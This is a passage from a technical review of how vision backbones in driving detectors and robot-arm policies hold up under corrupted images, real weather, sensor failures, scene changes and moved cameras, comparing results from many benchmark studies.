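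A detector can raise its score on clean images by using information that corruption destroys. Xie and colleagues tested BEVFormer with and without its memory of earlier frames. The memory raised its clean score from 0.413 to 0.517, but its corrupted score only from 0.286 to 0.313. BEVFormer therefore kept 60% of its clean score under corruption with the memory, compared with 69% without it. Earlier frames help a detector estimate speed, and speed estimates became much worse even under mild changes in lighting. Xie and colleagues also suspect that errors build up in BEVFormer's stored map, and that some detectors have overfitted to nuScenes.

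### Projection, pretraining and several frames

Xie and colleagues conclude that depth-free projection is more robust than depth-based projection. In their results, depth-free detectors keep on average 46% of their clean score in snow and 54% in darkness, compared with 22% and 34% for depth-based detectors. BEVDepth's depth estimates also change most in snow and darkness, the two conditions in which its score drops most.

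That pattern fits the mechanism, but the comparison is uneven. Eleven of the 12 depth-free detectors had a backbone already trained for 3D detection, compared with one of the 10 depth-based detectors. Most of the depth-based detectors also used images of 704 by 256 pixels, which have an eighth as many pixels as the 1,600 by 900 images many of the others used. SOLOFusion, which estimates depth, has the highest score on corrupted images.

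Xie and colleagues tested pretraining more fairly by training BEVDet with a ResNet-101 twice, once starting from the weights of FCOS3D, a detector that handles one camera at a time. With pretraining, BEVDet kept 37% of its clean score in darkness instead of 29%, and 69% under motion blur instead of 58%, but the clean score itself fell by 0.01. In fog it kept 55% instead of 64%, and pretraining did not help with dead cameras or lost frames. M-BEV, a method designed for missing views, hides parts of the input during pretraining. It raised the score of the detector PETR with dead cameras from 0.235 to 0.276.

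The benefit of using several frames depends on how a detector combines them. With lost frames, SOLOFusion kept 56% of its score using a short history, 51% using a long one of 16 frames and 64% using both. The version with both also balanced rare and common object classes during training, so the combined history may not be the only reason it did better. When a camera stays dead, its old images soon provide little information about the current scene. In visual checks, BEVFormer recovered objects from a lost frame but struggled with a dead camera.

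### Exchanging the backbone

PolarFormer scores nearly the same on clean images with a ResNet-101 as with VoVNet-V2, another convolutional network. Under motion blur, the ResNet version kept 70% of its clean score and the VoVNet version kept 51%. In snow, the VoVNet version kept 54% and the ResNet version 50%. A second detector, SRCN3D, showed the same pattern. VoVNet was also pretrained to estimate depth, so architecture is not the only difference.

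In BEVDet, a small Swin transformer scored higher than ResNet-50 on clean images (0.404 against 0.377) but lower in darkness (0.049 against 0.110). Hesse and colleagues found that transformers kept more of their accuracy on average on corrupted ImageNet images, but the BEVDet result shows that this advantage may not hold for a particular detector and condition.

Barın and colleagues replaced the ResNet-101 in SimpleBEV with the vision transformer DINOv2, keeping most of its weights fixed and training small additions to its attention layers. The models had to mark the area that vehicles cover on the map. At the lower image resolution, the ResNet and the medium-sized DINOv2 both scored 42.3% for overlap with the true areas, and a larger DINOv2 scored 43.4%. Under RoboBEV's corruptions, the ResNet version kept less than 30% of its score in darkness and less than 40% under motion blur. The larger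 DINOv2 kept at least 60% under every corruption except dead cameras and lost frames, where all three models did about equally badly. DINOv2 had seen far more images in pretraining, so its advantage cannot be attributed to attention alone.

Whether a strong pretrained backbone helps depends on how it is trained. When Xie and colleagues put a frozen CLIP encoder into BEVDet, the clean score fell from 0.350 to 0.222, and the share of it kept under corruption fell from 59% to 53%. Training the detection head first and then fine-tuning the whole network raised the clean score to 0.371 and the share to 61%.

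More recent backbone swaps, tested on clean images, also give mixed results. In *Foundation4D* (2026), the detector RayDN reached an mAP of 49.9% with a large DINOv3 backbone, less than with EVA02, another large transformer. *Object Concepts Emerge from Motion* (2026) compared backbones inside BEVFormer V2 at low resolution. Its own Swin transformer, which learns from motion, clearly beat DINOv3 among small networks but lost to it among large ones. Neither ranking shows which backbone would do best in snow. *RESBev* (2026) instead adds a module to the existing detector, which improved several bird's-eye-view models under familiar and unfamiliar corruptions.

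### Simulated weather and real weather

RoboBEV adds snow and darkness to its images digitally. Xie and colleagues support the realism of these effects by showing that the altered images have similar distributions of pixel brightness to real bad-weather images. This is weak evidence, because brightness distributions do not predict the damage to detection in their own results. Motion blur barely changes the distribution but lowers detectors' scores by about 40%.

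In the same study, FCOS3D trained only on daytime images had an mAP of 30.5% by day and 1.6% on real night drives. Adding the simulated corruptions to the training images raised the night figure to 2.7%, a large relative gain, but the detector still found almost nothing. Real rain did less harm. A version trained on dry weather fell from 29.7% to 21.5% in rain, or to 22.7% with the corruptions added to its training images.

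Chu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *RaCFormer*, divided the nuScenes validation drives by real weather and light. The figures are mAP:

| Detector | Sensors | Sunny | Rainy | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayFormer | Cameras | 44.7% | 49.1% | 45.7% | 27.3% |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 62.9% | 59.2% | 62.8% | 35.4% |
| RaCFormer | Cameras and radar | 53.2% | 55.7% | 54.1% | 31.6% |

RayFormer, the camera detector, keeps 60% of its daytime mAP at night, and the lidar detector keeps 56%. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness can hardly explain its loss. The night drives must be harder for other reasons, perhaps because they contain different objects, so the camera detector's loss cannot all be due to darkness. RayFormer also did better in rain than in sunshine, which suggests that the rainy drives are easier in some respects or that the rain was light. Its training data included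 night drives, while FCOS3D was trained only on daytime ones, which may be much of the reason RayFormer kept 60% of its mAP and FCOS3D only 5%.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether simulated weather can at least be used to rank models correctly. For networks that label every pixel of a street scene, they compared scores under ImageNet-C's corruptions with scores on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The correlation was 0.76 for the average over all corruptions and 0.87 for snow, but only 0.35 for fog. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, with a correlation of 0.68.

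The correlation for night was 0.27, but the simulated change was in brightness, and ImageNet-C's version makes images lighter. The figure does not assess RoboBEV's separate darkness test. A high correlation also does not show how large the loss would be. RoboBEV's snow ranking is therefore more believable than its fog ranking, and its exact percentages are not forecasts for a real road.

### Lidar and radar when the cameras fail

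BEVFusion places camera and lidar features in the same map. In tests by Xie and colleagues, it scored an NDS of 0.714 on clean data, and a version trained on lidar alone scored 0.693. Damaged images did little harm when the lidar was working. The score was 0.696 when the cameras failed and 0.698 under motion blur. In darkness it fell to 0.679, slightly worse than with lidar alone. A camera-only version scored 0.108 in the dark.

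Cameras do not protect the system in the same way when lidar fails. When Xie and colleagues kept only the lidar points in the front quarter of the view, BEVFusion's mAP fell from 68.5% to 7.9%, although the same system trained on cameras alone reached 35.6%. The fused system had learned to depend on lidar and could not fall back on its six working cameras. The NDS fell only from 0.714 to 0.334, so it again understated the missed objects.

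Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, trained detectors for such failures. They added Grace-BEV, which gives the images a second route into the map without using lidar. A small network sets the balance between the two routes. During part of the training, a quarter of the samples have no lidar and another quarter have no images. The table gives mAP.

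| Detector | All sensors | All cameras lost | Lidar lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9% | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| BEVFusion, trained with missing sensors | 56.1% | 44.1% | 12.1% |
| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 68.3% | 63.6% | 32.8% |
| MEFormer | 70.5% | 62.1% | 41.0% |

Hiding sensors during training was not enough by itself, and it lowered the ordinary score by almost 11 points. With Grace-BEV, the detector scored 32.6% without lidar, matching its camera-only starting point. MEFormer, which combines the sensors through attention, scored higher still without lidar.

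Radar is cheaper than lidar and gives coarser positions, but it also helps. Chu and colleagues measured average precision for cars as cameras dropped out:

| Detector | All six cameras | One lost | Three lost | All lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayFormer, cameras only | 52.0% | 44.4% | 24.0% | 0% |
| CRN, with radar | 68.8% | 62.4% | 48.9% | 12.8% |
| RaCFormer, with radar | 71.5% | 65.6% | 53.7% | 27.2% |

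With half the cameras missing, RaCFormer kept 75% of its precision, while the camera-only detector kept 46%. Without radar, RaCFormer scored 52.8%, about the same as the camera-only detector, so in this case adding radar did not make the detector dependent on it.

These tests all impair one kind of sensor and leave the other intact, which is realistic for a broken cable or a dark street but not for a snowstorm. Zhang and colleagues also simulated weather that affects cameras and lidar together. At the third of five snow severity levels, BEVFusion's mAP was 28.1%, no better than the 28.5% of CenterPoint, which uses lidar alone. Grace-BEV raised it to 31.8%. At the highest level, no detector exceeded 3%. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also found larger losses when heavy fog, snow or blur affected both sensors than when they affected only one.

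*RAF* (2026) added cameras to detectors that use lidar and radar. Clear images improved detection, but when the lenses were fully covered, the ordinary combined systems performed worse than the detectors without cameras. A gate trained to suppress unreliable image features removed most of this harm.

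## Robot arms under changed lighting, textures and clutter

Tests of robot arms in changed scenes report success rates instead of detection scores. The changes can be as ordinary as a moved lamp, a different table top or a few extra objects on the workbench.

### Fifteen frozen encoders in ten tasks

In *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) compared 15 pretrained encoders, five of them ResNet-50s and ten of them vision transformers. They froze each encoder and trained a two-layer policy to copy 10 demonstrations, using the encoder's features and readings of the arm's position as input.

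The ten tasks came from two simulators, FrankaKitchen (such as opening a microwave or turning a knob) and Meta-World (such as hammering a nail or putting a ring on a peg). With two camera angles and three random seeds per task, each encoder had 60 policies. Each policy was then tested zero-shot, meaning without further training, on ten changed versions of its scene. The changes were new lighting, new textures, and one, three or nine added household objects. This made 9,000 evaluations across the 15 encoders.

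### How the encoders trained for manipulation lost their lead

Four of the encoders were designed for robot control. Two of these, R3M and VIP, are ResNet-50s trained on Ego4D, a collection of first-person videos of daily activities. R3M learns to give frames more similar features the closer together they are in time, and to match videos with written descriptions. VIP learns features whose distance from those of a goal image indicates how much of the task remains. Both were trained on about 4.3 million frames, compared with 1.2 million photographs for the ImageNet encoders.

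R3M and VIP clearly beat the standard ImageNet encoders in the scenes used for training, but lost this lead when the scenes changed. The best of the four encoders designed for robot control then ranked seventh out of 15. A small transformer trained on ImageNet with DINO, a self-supervised method, did better in the changed scenes than R3M, VIP and the larger version of MVP, a transformer trained on videos of hands and objects. The smaller MVP's average success rate fell from 39.9% to 6.6%. R3M's lead in the familiar scenes may also be partly due to its developers having evaluated it in the same environments.

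Burns and colleagues suspect that augmentation during pretraining matters more than whether the images have labels. R3M and VIP used only random crops, and MVP used no augmentation. DINO used crops, colour changes and blurring. An encoder trained to ignore such changes should cope better with new lighting. But the encoders also differ in training objectives and data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation.

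A separate simulation study, *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023), supports the finding about R3M. Policies trained on frozen ResNet-50 versions of R3M and CLIP did well in the training scenes and much worse in changed ones. Of these changes, R3M handled only new distractors (objects irrelevant to the task) well. CLIP did about as well as a small convolutional network trained from scratch, but better with new object textures.

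### Three pairs of ResNets and transformers

Six of the seven encoders that did best under shift were transformers. To judge the effect of architecture, Burns and colleagues compared three pairs of encoders, each made up of a transformer and a ResNet-50 that shared a pretraining method and data. The transformer was much stronger under shift when both were trained with ImageNet labels or both with DINO. With MoCo v3, the two performed about equally well.

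The DINO pair is the best-controlled comparison, since both networks were trained with the same recipe and had 22 or 23 million parameters. In the supervised pair, the transformer had also learned from a larger network by distillation, while the ResNet used standard downloadable weights. The supervised result may therefore overstate the effect of architecture, as the early comparisons on image benchmarks did. Three pairs are too few to show how much the advantage depends on pretraining.

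### Which measurements predicted success under shift

Testing an encoder with 60 policies takes a lot of computation, so a simpler measurement that predicts the outcome would be useful. Success in the training scenes partly predicted success in changed ones, with large exceptions such as the smaller MVP. ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor for the transformers. Burns and colleagues measured this accuracy using publicly available classification layers already trained on the frozen features, and left out encoders that had no such layer.

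Shape bias, the share of answers that follow shape on images with swapped textures, correlated strongly with success for ResNets but hardly at all for transformers. The ResNet result depends on only three networks, because R3M and VIP lacked the classification layer that the test needs. Three networks would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

The best predictor for transformers was how well their attention picks out objects. Many vision transformers have one extra vector that gathers information from all the patches. The attention weights of this vector form a map of the image, which Burns and colleagues averaged over the last attention layer and turned into a mask. They compared the mask with the true outline of the object, using the Jaccard index:

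J = pixels in both the mask and the object / pixels in either

J is the number of pixels shared by an object and the mask from a transformer's attention map, divided by the number covered by either. If the object covers 100 pixels, the mask covers 120 and they share 80, J is 80/140, or 0.57. Transformers with a high average J on ordinary photographs had higher success rates in the changed robot scenes. They also kept the highest success rates as the number of added objects rose to nine. A plausible explanation is that these encoders keep the object's features separate from those of the table and the clutter. A ResNet has no attention map, so J cannot be used to rank the convolutional backbones.

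Later work found that neither shape bias nor segmentation is a dependable guide. Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*, trained diffusion policies on nine frozen encoders, including a ResNet-18 and R3M. They then calculated how well several measurements correlated with success in four simulated settings, where 1 is a perfect positive relation and 0 is none:

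| Measurement | Meta-World | RoboCasa | SimplerEnv, Google robot | SimplerEnv, WidowX arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.59 | 0.24 | −0.66 | −0.25 |
| Shape bias | −0.91 | −0.29 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Segmentation | −0.27 | 0.53 | −0.48 | 0.05 |
| State prediction | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

With nine encoders, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Among the first three measurements, only shape bias in Meta-World reaches this threshold, and there the encoders with more shape bias did worse. State prediction, Dong and colleagues' own measurement, reaches it in all four settings. It involves training linear layers to predict the simulator's true state from the encoder's features, including the position, orientation, size and material of each object and the angles of the robot's joints. For a ResNet in Meta-World, this takes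 about 4 minutes, while training and evaluating a full policy takes about 30 hours.

These correlations do not directly refute the 2023 result, because most of the settings do not deliberately change the scene between training and testing. RoboCasa does have a marked shift, and segmentation predicts best there.

### Ten trials per encoder on a real robot

Burns and colleagues also tested real arms on picking up a screwdriver. They trained the ACT policy on 50 demonstrations, replacing its usual ResNet with one of two transformers of equal size. In the test, they changed the direction of the light and the position of the screwdriver. The policy with MoCo v3 weights succeeded in 4 of 10 trials, and the one with MVP weights succeeded in none.

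The result is consistent with the segmentation scores, but it is weak evidence. Even if the two encoders were equally good, one of them would get all four successes about 9% of the time. Moving the screwdriver also tests more than robustness to changed appearance. The trial didn't include a ResNet, so it doesn't show whether the transformers' advantage in simulation carries over to a real arm.

### Which changes do the most damage

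Annie Xie and colleagues measured how each kind of change affected a real mobile robot. Its policy, RT-1, used a convolutional EfficientNet-B3 pretrained on ImageNet and was trained on more than 115,000 demonstrations. The robot had to pick up a named object, such as a drink can, from a cabinet top.

*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 kinds of change across 20 simulated tasks. The two strongest policies in the study, PerAct and RVT, used depth as well as colour. PerAct divides the workspace into small cubes, and RVT draws new views of the scene from a 3D reconstruction. Neither has a standard convolutional image backbone. The table compares success rates in the two studies. The figures for PerAct and RVT are averages of the published results for the 20 tasks.

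| Change | RT-1, real robot | PerAct, simulation | RVT, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 34.5% | 43.6% |
| Background | 88.9% | 33.5% | 46.4% |
| Lighting | 83.3% | 29.1% | 34.0% |
| Added or new distractors | 80.6% | 27.1% | 18.8% |
| Table texture | 52.8% | 23.2% | 45.2% |
| Colour of the object to handle | not tested | 24.0% | 26.0% |

New backgrounds did little harm to any of the three policies. A new table texture was the most damaging of these changes for RT-1 and PerAct but had no clear effect on RVT. RVT's success rate fell by more than half when distractors appeared. The effect of each change evidently depends on the policy, so a ranking from one robot may not hold for another. The RT-1 percentages also come from only a few dozen trials per kind of change, too few to separate the effects of lighting and distractors.

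Annie Xie and colleagues used the same patterned paper for the new backgrounds and the new table tops. The paper lowered RT-1's success by 3 points when it was on the wall behind the workspace, and by 39 points when it was under the objects the robot had to find and grasp.

Two changes at once usually did about as much harm as the more harmful change alone. RT-1 succeeded in 52.8% of trials with a new table texture and in 50.0% with both a new texture and new distractors. In simulation, 16 of 21 pairs of changes were within 6% of the more harmful change alone. But when Pumacay and colleagues applied all the changes at once, PerAct's success rate fell from 34.5% to 6.4%.

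THE COLOSSEUM also includes a policy built on a frozen R3M ResNet-50, but it succeeded too rarely for its results to show much about robustness. Even without any change, it succeeded at least once in only 5 of the 20 tasks, and its average success rate was about 3%. Its best task was closing a box, where success fell from 8 of 25 trials (32%) to 0 of 25 with a new box colour, a new table texture or added distractors.

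On a real arm, changing the object colour lowered PerAct's success rate by 82.6%. The policy had learned each of its four tasks from only five demonstrations, and its pretraining could not have taught it to treat red and blue pegs as the same kind of object.

The size of a change in an image is a poor predictor of how much a robot's performance will fall. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) had simulated robots find a named object, such as a bed, in a house. They changed one feature of the house at a time and kept the floor plan the same. For an agent using a small convolutional network trained from scratch, replacing only the target object with another of its kind shifted the image's colours by about one step out of 255, but lowered success from 94% to 58%. New lighting shifted the colours by about five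 steps without lowering success. Across eight kinds of agent, new surfaces on walls, floors and ceilings lowered average success from 94% to 66%, while clutter had no effect. These robots only had to move around, so clutter may affect them less than it would an arm reaching between objects.

### Domain randomisation

In domain randomisation, the designer changes the look of the training scenes at random so that the policy cannot rely on it. If every demonstration takes place on a white table, a policy can find a block by looking for the dark region. If the table is white, striped or black at random, that shortcut stops working. In behaviour cloning, training then minimises

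average over s and r of ‖π(image(s, r)) − a(s)‖²

Here s is the arrangement of the robot and objects, r is a random choice of textures, lighting and other features, π is the policy and a(s) is the demonstrated action. The action depends on s but not on r, so the policy does best by choosing the same action for a given s, whatever the scene looks like. Varying r is easy in a simulator because a program can quickly change a table's texture. The designer still has to choose the range of r, and a change outside that range may cause failures. Some features, such as the table's height, also affect the correct action, so the demonstrations must vary with them.

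Annie Xie and colleagues measured the benefit in three simulated tasks. They trained policies on 5 to 100 randomised scenes, keeping the total number of demonstrations fixed at 1,000 or 2,000 depending on the task. They measured the generalisation gap, which is the success rate in the training scenes minus that in changed scenes. The largest gap for any kind of change fell from 0.4 with 5 training scenes to less than 0.1 with 100. Part of this reduction came from some policies doing slightly worse in their training scenes as the variety grew, but success in the changed scenes also rose.

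Training PerAct on demonstrations that included all the changes in THE COLOSSEUM also raised its success rate in tests with every change, from 6.4% to 27.5%. That was still below the 34.5% that the version trained without the changes reached in unchanged scenes. Pumacay and colleagues conclude that the changes make the tasks themselves harder, even for a policy trained on them.

Altering the recorded images takes less work than changing the scenes, but its benefit varies. On the real robot, random crops helped RT-1 most with new camera positions and new table textures. In the navigation study, random colour changes during training did not reliably improve the convolutional agent's performance.

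Variety can also come from recordings of other tasks. About 65% of RT-1's demonstrations came from other settings and showed other skills, such as opening a fridge. When Annie Xie and colleagues left these out, RT-1 did about as well in familiar scenes but considerably worse in changed ones. Such recordings could not fully replace demonstrations of the task itself. Training on a mixed dataset no larger than the set of task recordings gave a 44.4% success rate with new distractors, compared with 75.0% for training on the task recordings alone.

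### Newer rankings and fine-tuned encoders

The 2023 ranking applies to frozen encoders, but designers often train the backbone together with the policy. Burns and colleagues ran a small test of fine-tuning in FrankaKitchen, with 25 demonstrations per task, and the encoders designed for manipulation still ranked below the others.

Fine-tuning a pretrained backbone can greatly affect a robot policy's success rate. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, a policy with a fine-tuned DINOv2 succeeded in 97.0% of trials on the LIBERO tasks, compared with 77.2% when DINOv2 was frozen. A transformer trained from scratch reached 78.1%, so pretraining helped only when DINOv2 was fine-tuned.

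Fine-tuning can also change how encoders rank, so scores with frozen encoders may not show which one will perform best after fine-tuning. With frozen encoders in Meta-World, Dong and colleagues measured success rates of 65.0% for a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, 62.6% for one trained to fill in missing parts of images, and 56.2% for CLIP. After fine-tuning, CLIP reached 76.5%, the ImageNet transformer 68.3%, and the image-filling transformer 64.8%.

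The same study found no encoder that was best everywhere, even among frozen ones. ImageNet encoders did well in Meta-World's simple graphics, and the DINO encoders did well in RoboCasa's detailed kitchens. R3M did well in SimplerEnv, which imitates real robot laboratories. Dong and colleagues attribute this to R3M's pretraining on real robot images, although the videos used to pretrain it show people. So R3M's weak results under shift in 2023 do not make it a poor choice for every robot.

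*HIVE-Bench* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 encoders on 24 simulated two-handed tasks. Half the tasks come from RoboTwin, which randomises clutter, lighting and textures. On these tasks, policies using frozen encoders succeeded in 49.4% of trials with DINOv2, 25.1% with VC-1 and 22.7% with Voltron. VC-1 and Voltron, which were pretrained for robotics, ranked 16th and 17th. This fits the 2023 finding that such pretraining does not guarantee good performance in varied scenes. However, the transformer trained with image labels ranked 19th, at 18.6%, whereas its counterpart in 2023 had beaten R3M and MVP under shift. On the other 12 tasks, set in RoboCasa kitchens, VC-1 ranked seventh.

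Fine-tuning improved all five encoders that Liang and colleagues tested in both sets of tasks, but the gains varied widely. On RoboTwin, VGGT-Ω, a network trained to reconstruct 3D scenes, rose from 50.0% to 76.1%, while DINOv2 rose only from 49.4% to 51.6%. Fine-tuning changed the ranking of the five encoders in the kitchens but not on RoboTwin. ImageNet accuracy was again a weak predictor, with rank correlations of 0.07 in the kitchens and 0.38 on RoboTwin.

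The navigation study is more comparable to the 2023 tests because it changed the scenes only after training. In scenes with new surfaces, lighting, sky and objects, the convolutional agent trained from scratch succeeded in 29% of trials. The same learning method reached 65% with a frozen DINOv2 but only 27% with a frozen transformer trained to fill in missing parts of images. Whether a transformer improved the success rate evidently depended on its pretraining.

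It is not yet known whether a ResNet trained together with its policy, as in ACT and Diffusion Policy, would still fall behind a matched transformer when the lighting or the table changes. HIVE-Bench includes no ResNet, and Dong and colleagues fine-tuned only transformers.

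## Robot arms after the camera has moved

Moving the camera shifts everything in the image, including the robot's own arm, whereas a new lamp or table top changes the colours but leaves each object at the same pixels. In *InfiNoVA*, Gottam, Rueckert and Dave (2026) trained a small vision-language-action model on four tasks with a real arm. It succeeded in 65.3% of trials when the external camera stayed in its training position, and in 7.5% when the camera was in random positions. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) reports that camera changes lowered the success rate of such models from over 90% to below 30% on the simulated LIBERO-Plus tests.

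A policy trained with one fixed camera can learn to map pixels directly to positions, because an object at a given pixel is always at the same spot on the table. Moving the camera makes this mapping wrong, so the policy reaches for the wrong spot even if its backbone still recognises the object.

### Spatial softmax

Many ResNet-based policies use spatial softmax, which reduces each feature map to one expected image coordinate. *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) introduced it as a replacement for pooling, and Chi and colleagues use it in Diffusion Policy. If a(i, j) is a feature map's response in cell (i, j), the layer computes

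s(i, j) = exp(a(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(a(m, n)/τ)

x = Σ s(i, j) x(i, j) and y = Σ s(i, j) y(i, j)

The first sum runs over all cells (m, n), so the weights s add up to 1. The temperature τ sets how strongly the largest response dominates. The coordinates x(i, j) and y(i, j) of each cell run from −1 at one edge of the image to 1 at the other.

For example, suppose a feature that responds to a mug covers a single row of three cells at x = −1, 0 and 1, with τ = 1. When the mug is in the middle cell, the responses are 0, 4 and 0, the weights are about 0.02, 0.96 and 0.02, and the weighted average of x is 0. If the mug stays still but the camera slides left until the mug appears in the right-hand cell, the responses become 0, 0 and 4, and the average becomes 0.95. If one unit of x always corresponded to 20 cm on the table during training, the policy now reaches 19 cm to the right of the mug.

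Spatial softmax can also give a policy the wrong position when the camera has not moved. Two mugs, one at each end of the row, give responses of 4, 0 and 4. The expected coordinate is then 0, in the empty space between the mugs.

Spatial softmax often works well with fixed cameras. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of passing ResNet-18 features from 84-pixel images to a policy. Over three simulated tasks and three kinds of policy, average success was 90.0% with spatial softmax, 81.1% with average pooling, 71.9% with max pooling and 70.7% with all 4,608 features in one long vector. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, spatial softmax did worst, at 4.7% compared with 8.7% for the long vector. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025) found that spatial softmax helped slightly in familiar scenes but did poorly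 in changed ones.

### Changing one part of a policy at a time

Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, built a policy for moving cameras and then replaced one part at a time. They kept the training data and the part that generates actions the same. The full system combines three choices:

- **Encoder.** A partly fine-tuned DINOv2 processes the images, with some layers that attend across cameras.
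- **Dense features.** The system keeps the features of every image patch, and the action head can attend to each one.
- **Robot-frame positions.** Each patch carries its position in metres from the robot's base instead of its row and column in the image.

The system calculates these positions from the depth at each patch and the camera's known position. Suppose a camera directly above the robot's centre line sees the mug 20 cm to its right, and a camera 20 cm further right sees the mug straight ahead. Adding the camera's position to the mug's position relative to the camera gives the same position relative to the robot in both cases, 20 cm to the right (0 + 20 and 20 + 0).

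The positions enter the attention layers through rotary encoding, which makes the match between tokens i and j depend on

q(i) · R(p(j) − p(i)) k(j)

Here q and k are vectors computed from the two tokens, p is position, and R is a rotation whose angles are proportional to the difference in position. If i is the gripper and j is a patch showing a handle, the match depends on how far the handle is from the gripper, which does not change when the camera moves.

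The study uses three simulated tasks. In the first, the arm opens a cabinet by a small knob, using two randomly placed cameras behind its shoulders and one on its wrist. The score is how far the policy opens the cabinet, as a percentage of the angle an expert program reached. The score for the other two tasks, moving a can and fitting a square nut, is the percentage of successful trials. The average across tasks therefore combines two different measures and is not a success rate. All figures come from the best checkpoint of each training run, which probably inflates them slightly.

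| Policy | Cabinet, fixed cameras | Cabinet, random cameras | Can, random | Square, random | Average, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 69.1 | 64.4 | 96.7 | 29.3 | 63.5 |
| DINOv2 fine-tuned, no attention across cameras | 67.6 | 59.3 | 93.3 | 32.0 | 61.5 |
| DINOv2 frozen | 63.6 | 59.8 | 88.0 | 29.0 | 58.9 |
| ResNet-18 encoder | 67.2 | 60.9 | 84.7 | 26.0 | 57.2 |
| Image-based position codes | 59.1 | 39.5 | 68.7 | 24.0 | 44.1 |
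| Max pooling | 60.0 | 35.1 | 61.3 | 22.7 | 39.7 |
| Spatial softmax | 55.2 | 33.4 | 56.0 | 22.7 | 37.4 |
| ACT | 58.9 | 39.2 | 35.3 | 20.0 | 31.5 |
| Diffusion Policy | 56.1 | 33.2 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 12.4 |

Replacing the encoder with ResNet-18 lowered the average by 6.3 points, compared with 19.4 for using image-based position codes and 26.1 for compressing the features with spatial softmax. On the cabinet task, ResNet-18 scored slightly higher than the two simpler versions of DINOv2. Most of the loss therefore comes from how the policy passes features on. A convolutional backbone can work well with moving cameras if the rest of the policy preserves information about where things are.

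Compression probably causes the 26-point loss by removing both detail and robot-frame positions, since one vector that summarises a whole image has no single place in the room. Spatial softmax loses only 6.7 points compared with the version that keeps every patch but uses image-based codes, so dense features seem to help most when each one has a meaningful position.

In Chen and colleagues' tests with fixed cameras, spatial softmax beat max pooling by 18 points. With random cameras, it did no better than max pooling, which discards location altogether. This fits the mug example, since an image coordinate is useful only while it corresponds to the same place.

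Keeping more features helps only if the policy can use them well. Chen and colleagues flattened the whole grid into one vector and got their worst average result, while Nakura and colleagues let the action head attend to each patch. *Patch Policy* also uses attention. In its power-cable test, where the cameras stayed fixed, replacing the patches with one summary vector lowered success only from 70% to 60%, a difference of two trials out of 20.

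The last two rows of the table are complete policies that differ from the full system in several parts, so Diffusion Policy's score of 12.4 is not evidence about its ResNet backbone. On the cabinet task, it scored almost the same as the full system with spatial softmax. Something else in its design or training must explain why it fell behind on the other two tasks. Another team's Diffusion Policy succeeded in 23.1% of trials on a version of the can task, compared with 1.3% here.

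### Viewpoints outside the training range

In these tests, the camera positions were new but came from the same range as those in training. The shoulder cameras were about 0.8 to 1.2 m from the point they faced, and their horizontal direction varied within a 50° range on each side. Nakura and colleagues also tested the cabinet task from higher and more oblique viewpoints outside that range. The full system's score fell from 64.4 to 51.4, a relative robustness of 0.80.

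The score of an alternative that redraws the scene from fixed virtual cameras fell from 52.8 to 45.6. This was a larger share of its original score (0.86) than the full system kept, but the full system still opened the cabinet further. Training on varied cameras, a form of domain randomisation, so helps somewhat even when the camera moves outside the range used in training.

Other studies use "unseen" for much smaller changes. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) trains policies with cameras at 15° intervals and tests them at 5° steps in between, so every test view is within 5° of a training view. Its method, which estimates the camera's position relative to the robot, raised the average success rate of π0 at these views from 33.2% to 51.4%.

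### The need for calibration and depth

The full system needs a depth value for each patch and the position, direction and lens details of each camera, in training and in use. If someone knocks a camera, its recorded position is wrong until the next calibration. In simulation, the system tolerated the errors that Nakura and colleagues expect from a real calibration, about 1 cm and 1°. Its score fell as they added more noise to the depth values, but they had not trained it with such noise.

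Another version was trained on simulated microwaves and tested on a real arm, with a stereo network estimating depth. Over 30 trials with three pairs of cameras, this version grasped the handle more often and opened the door further than the two alternatives tested. These trials covered only one type of object.

### Telling the policy where the camera is

Camera conditioning requires calibration but not depth. Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, give the policy six extra numbers for each pixel, which describe the line in space along which the pixel looks:

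r = (d, C × d)

Here d is the direction of the line, C is the camera's position and × is the cross product. Two side-by-side cameras that face the same way have the same d at their central pixels but different values of C × d. As with driving cameras, the policy still has to infer the distance.

Jiang and colleagues trained three policies on six simulated tasks with varied cameras. Conditioning raised average success from 25.4% to 35.3% for ACT, from 17.3% to 27.9% for Diffusion Policy, and from 31.3% to 43.1% for SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. Success rose on every task, by 0.4 to 34.8 points. Without conditioning, a policy needed several times as many training cameras to reach the same success rate. Starting ACT's ResNet from ImageNet or R3M weights instead of random ones made little difference, which again suggests that the backbone is not the main problem.

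The experiments also showed that policies could work out the camera's position from the background, meaning the table and floor, when the robot always stood at the same place on the table. ACT did worse on all six tasks when the robot and table moved around, and conditioning helped most in that setting. A test with varied cameras but a fixed background can therefore overstate how well a policy will work in a new workspace.

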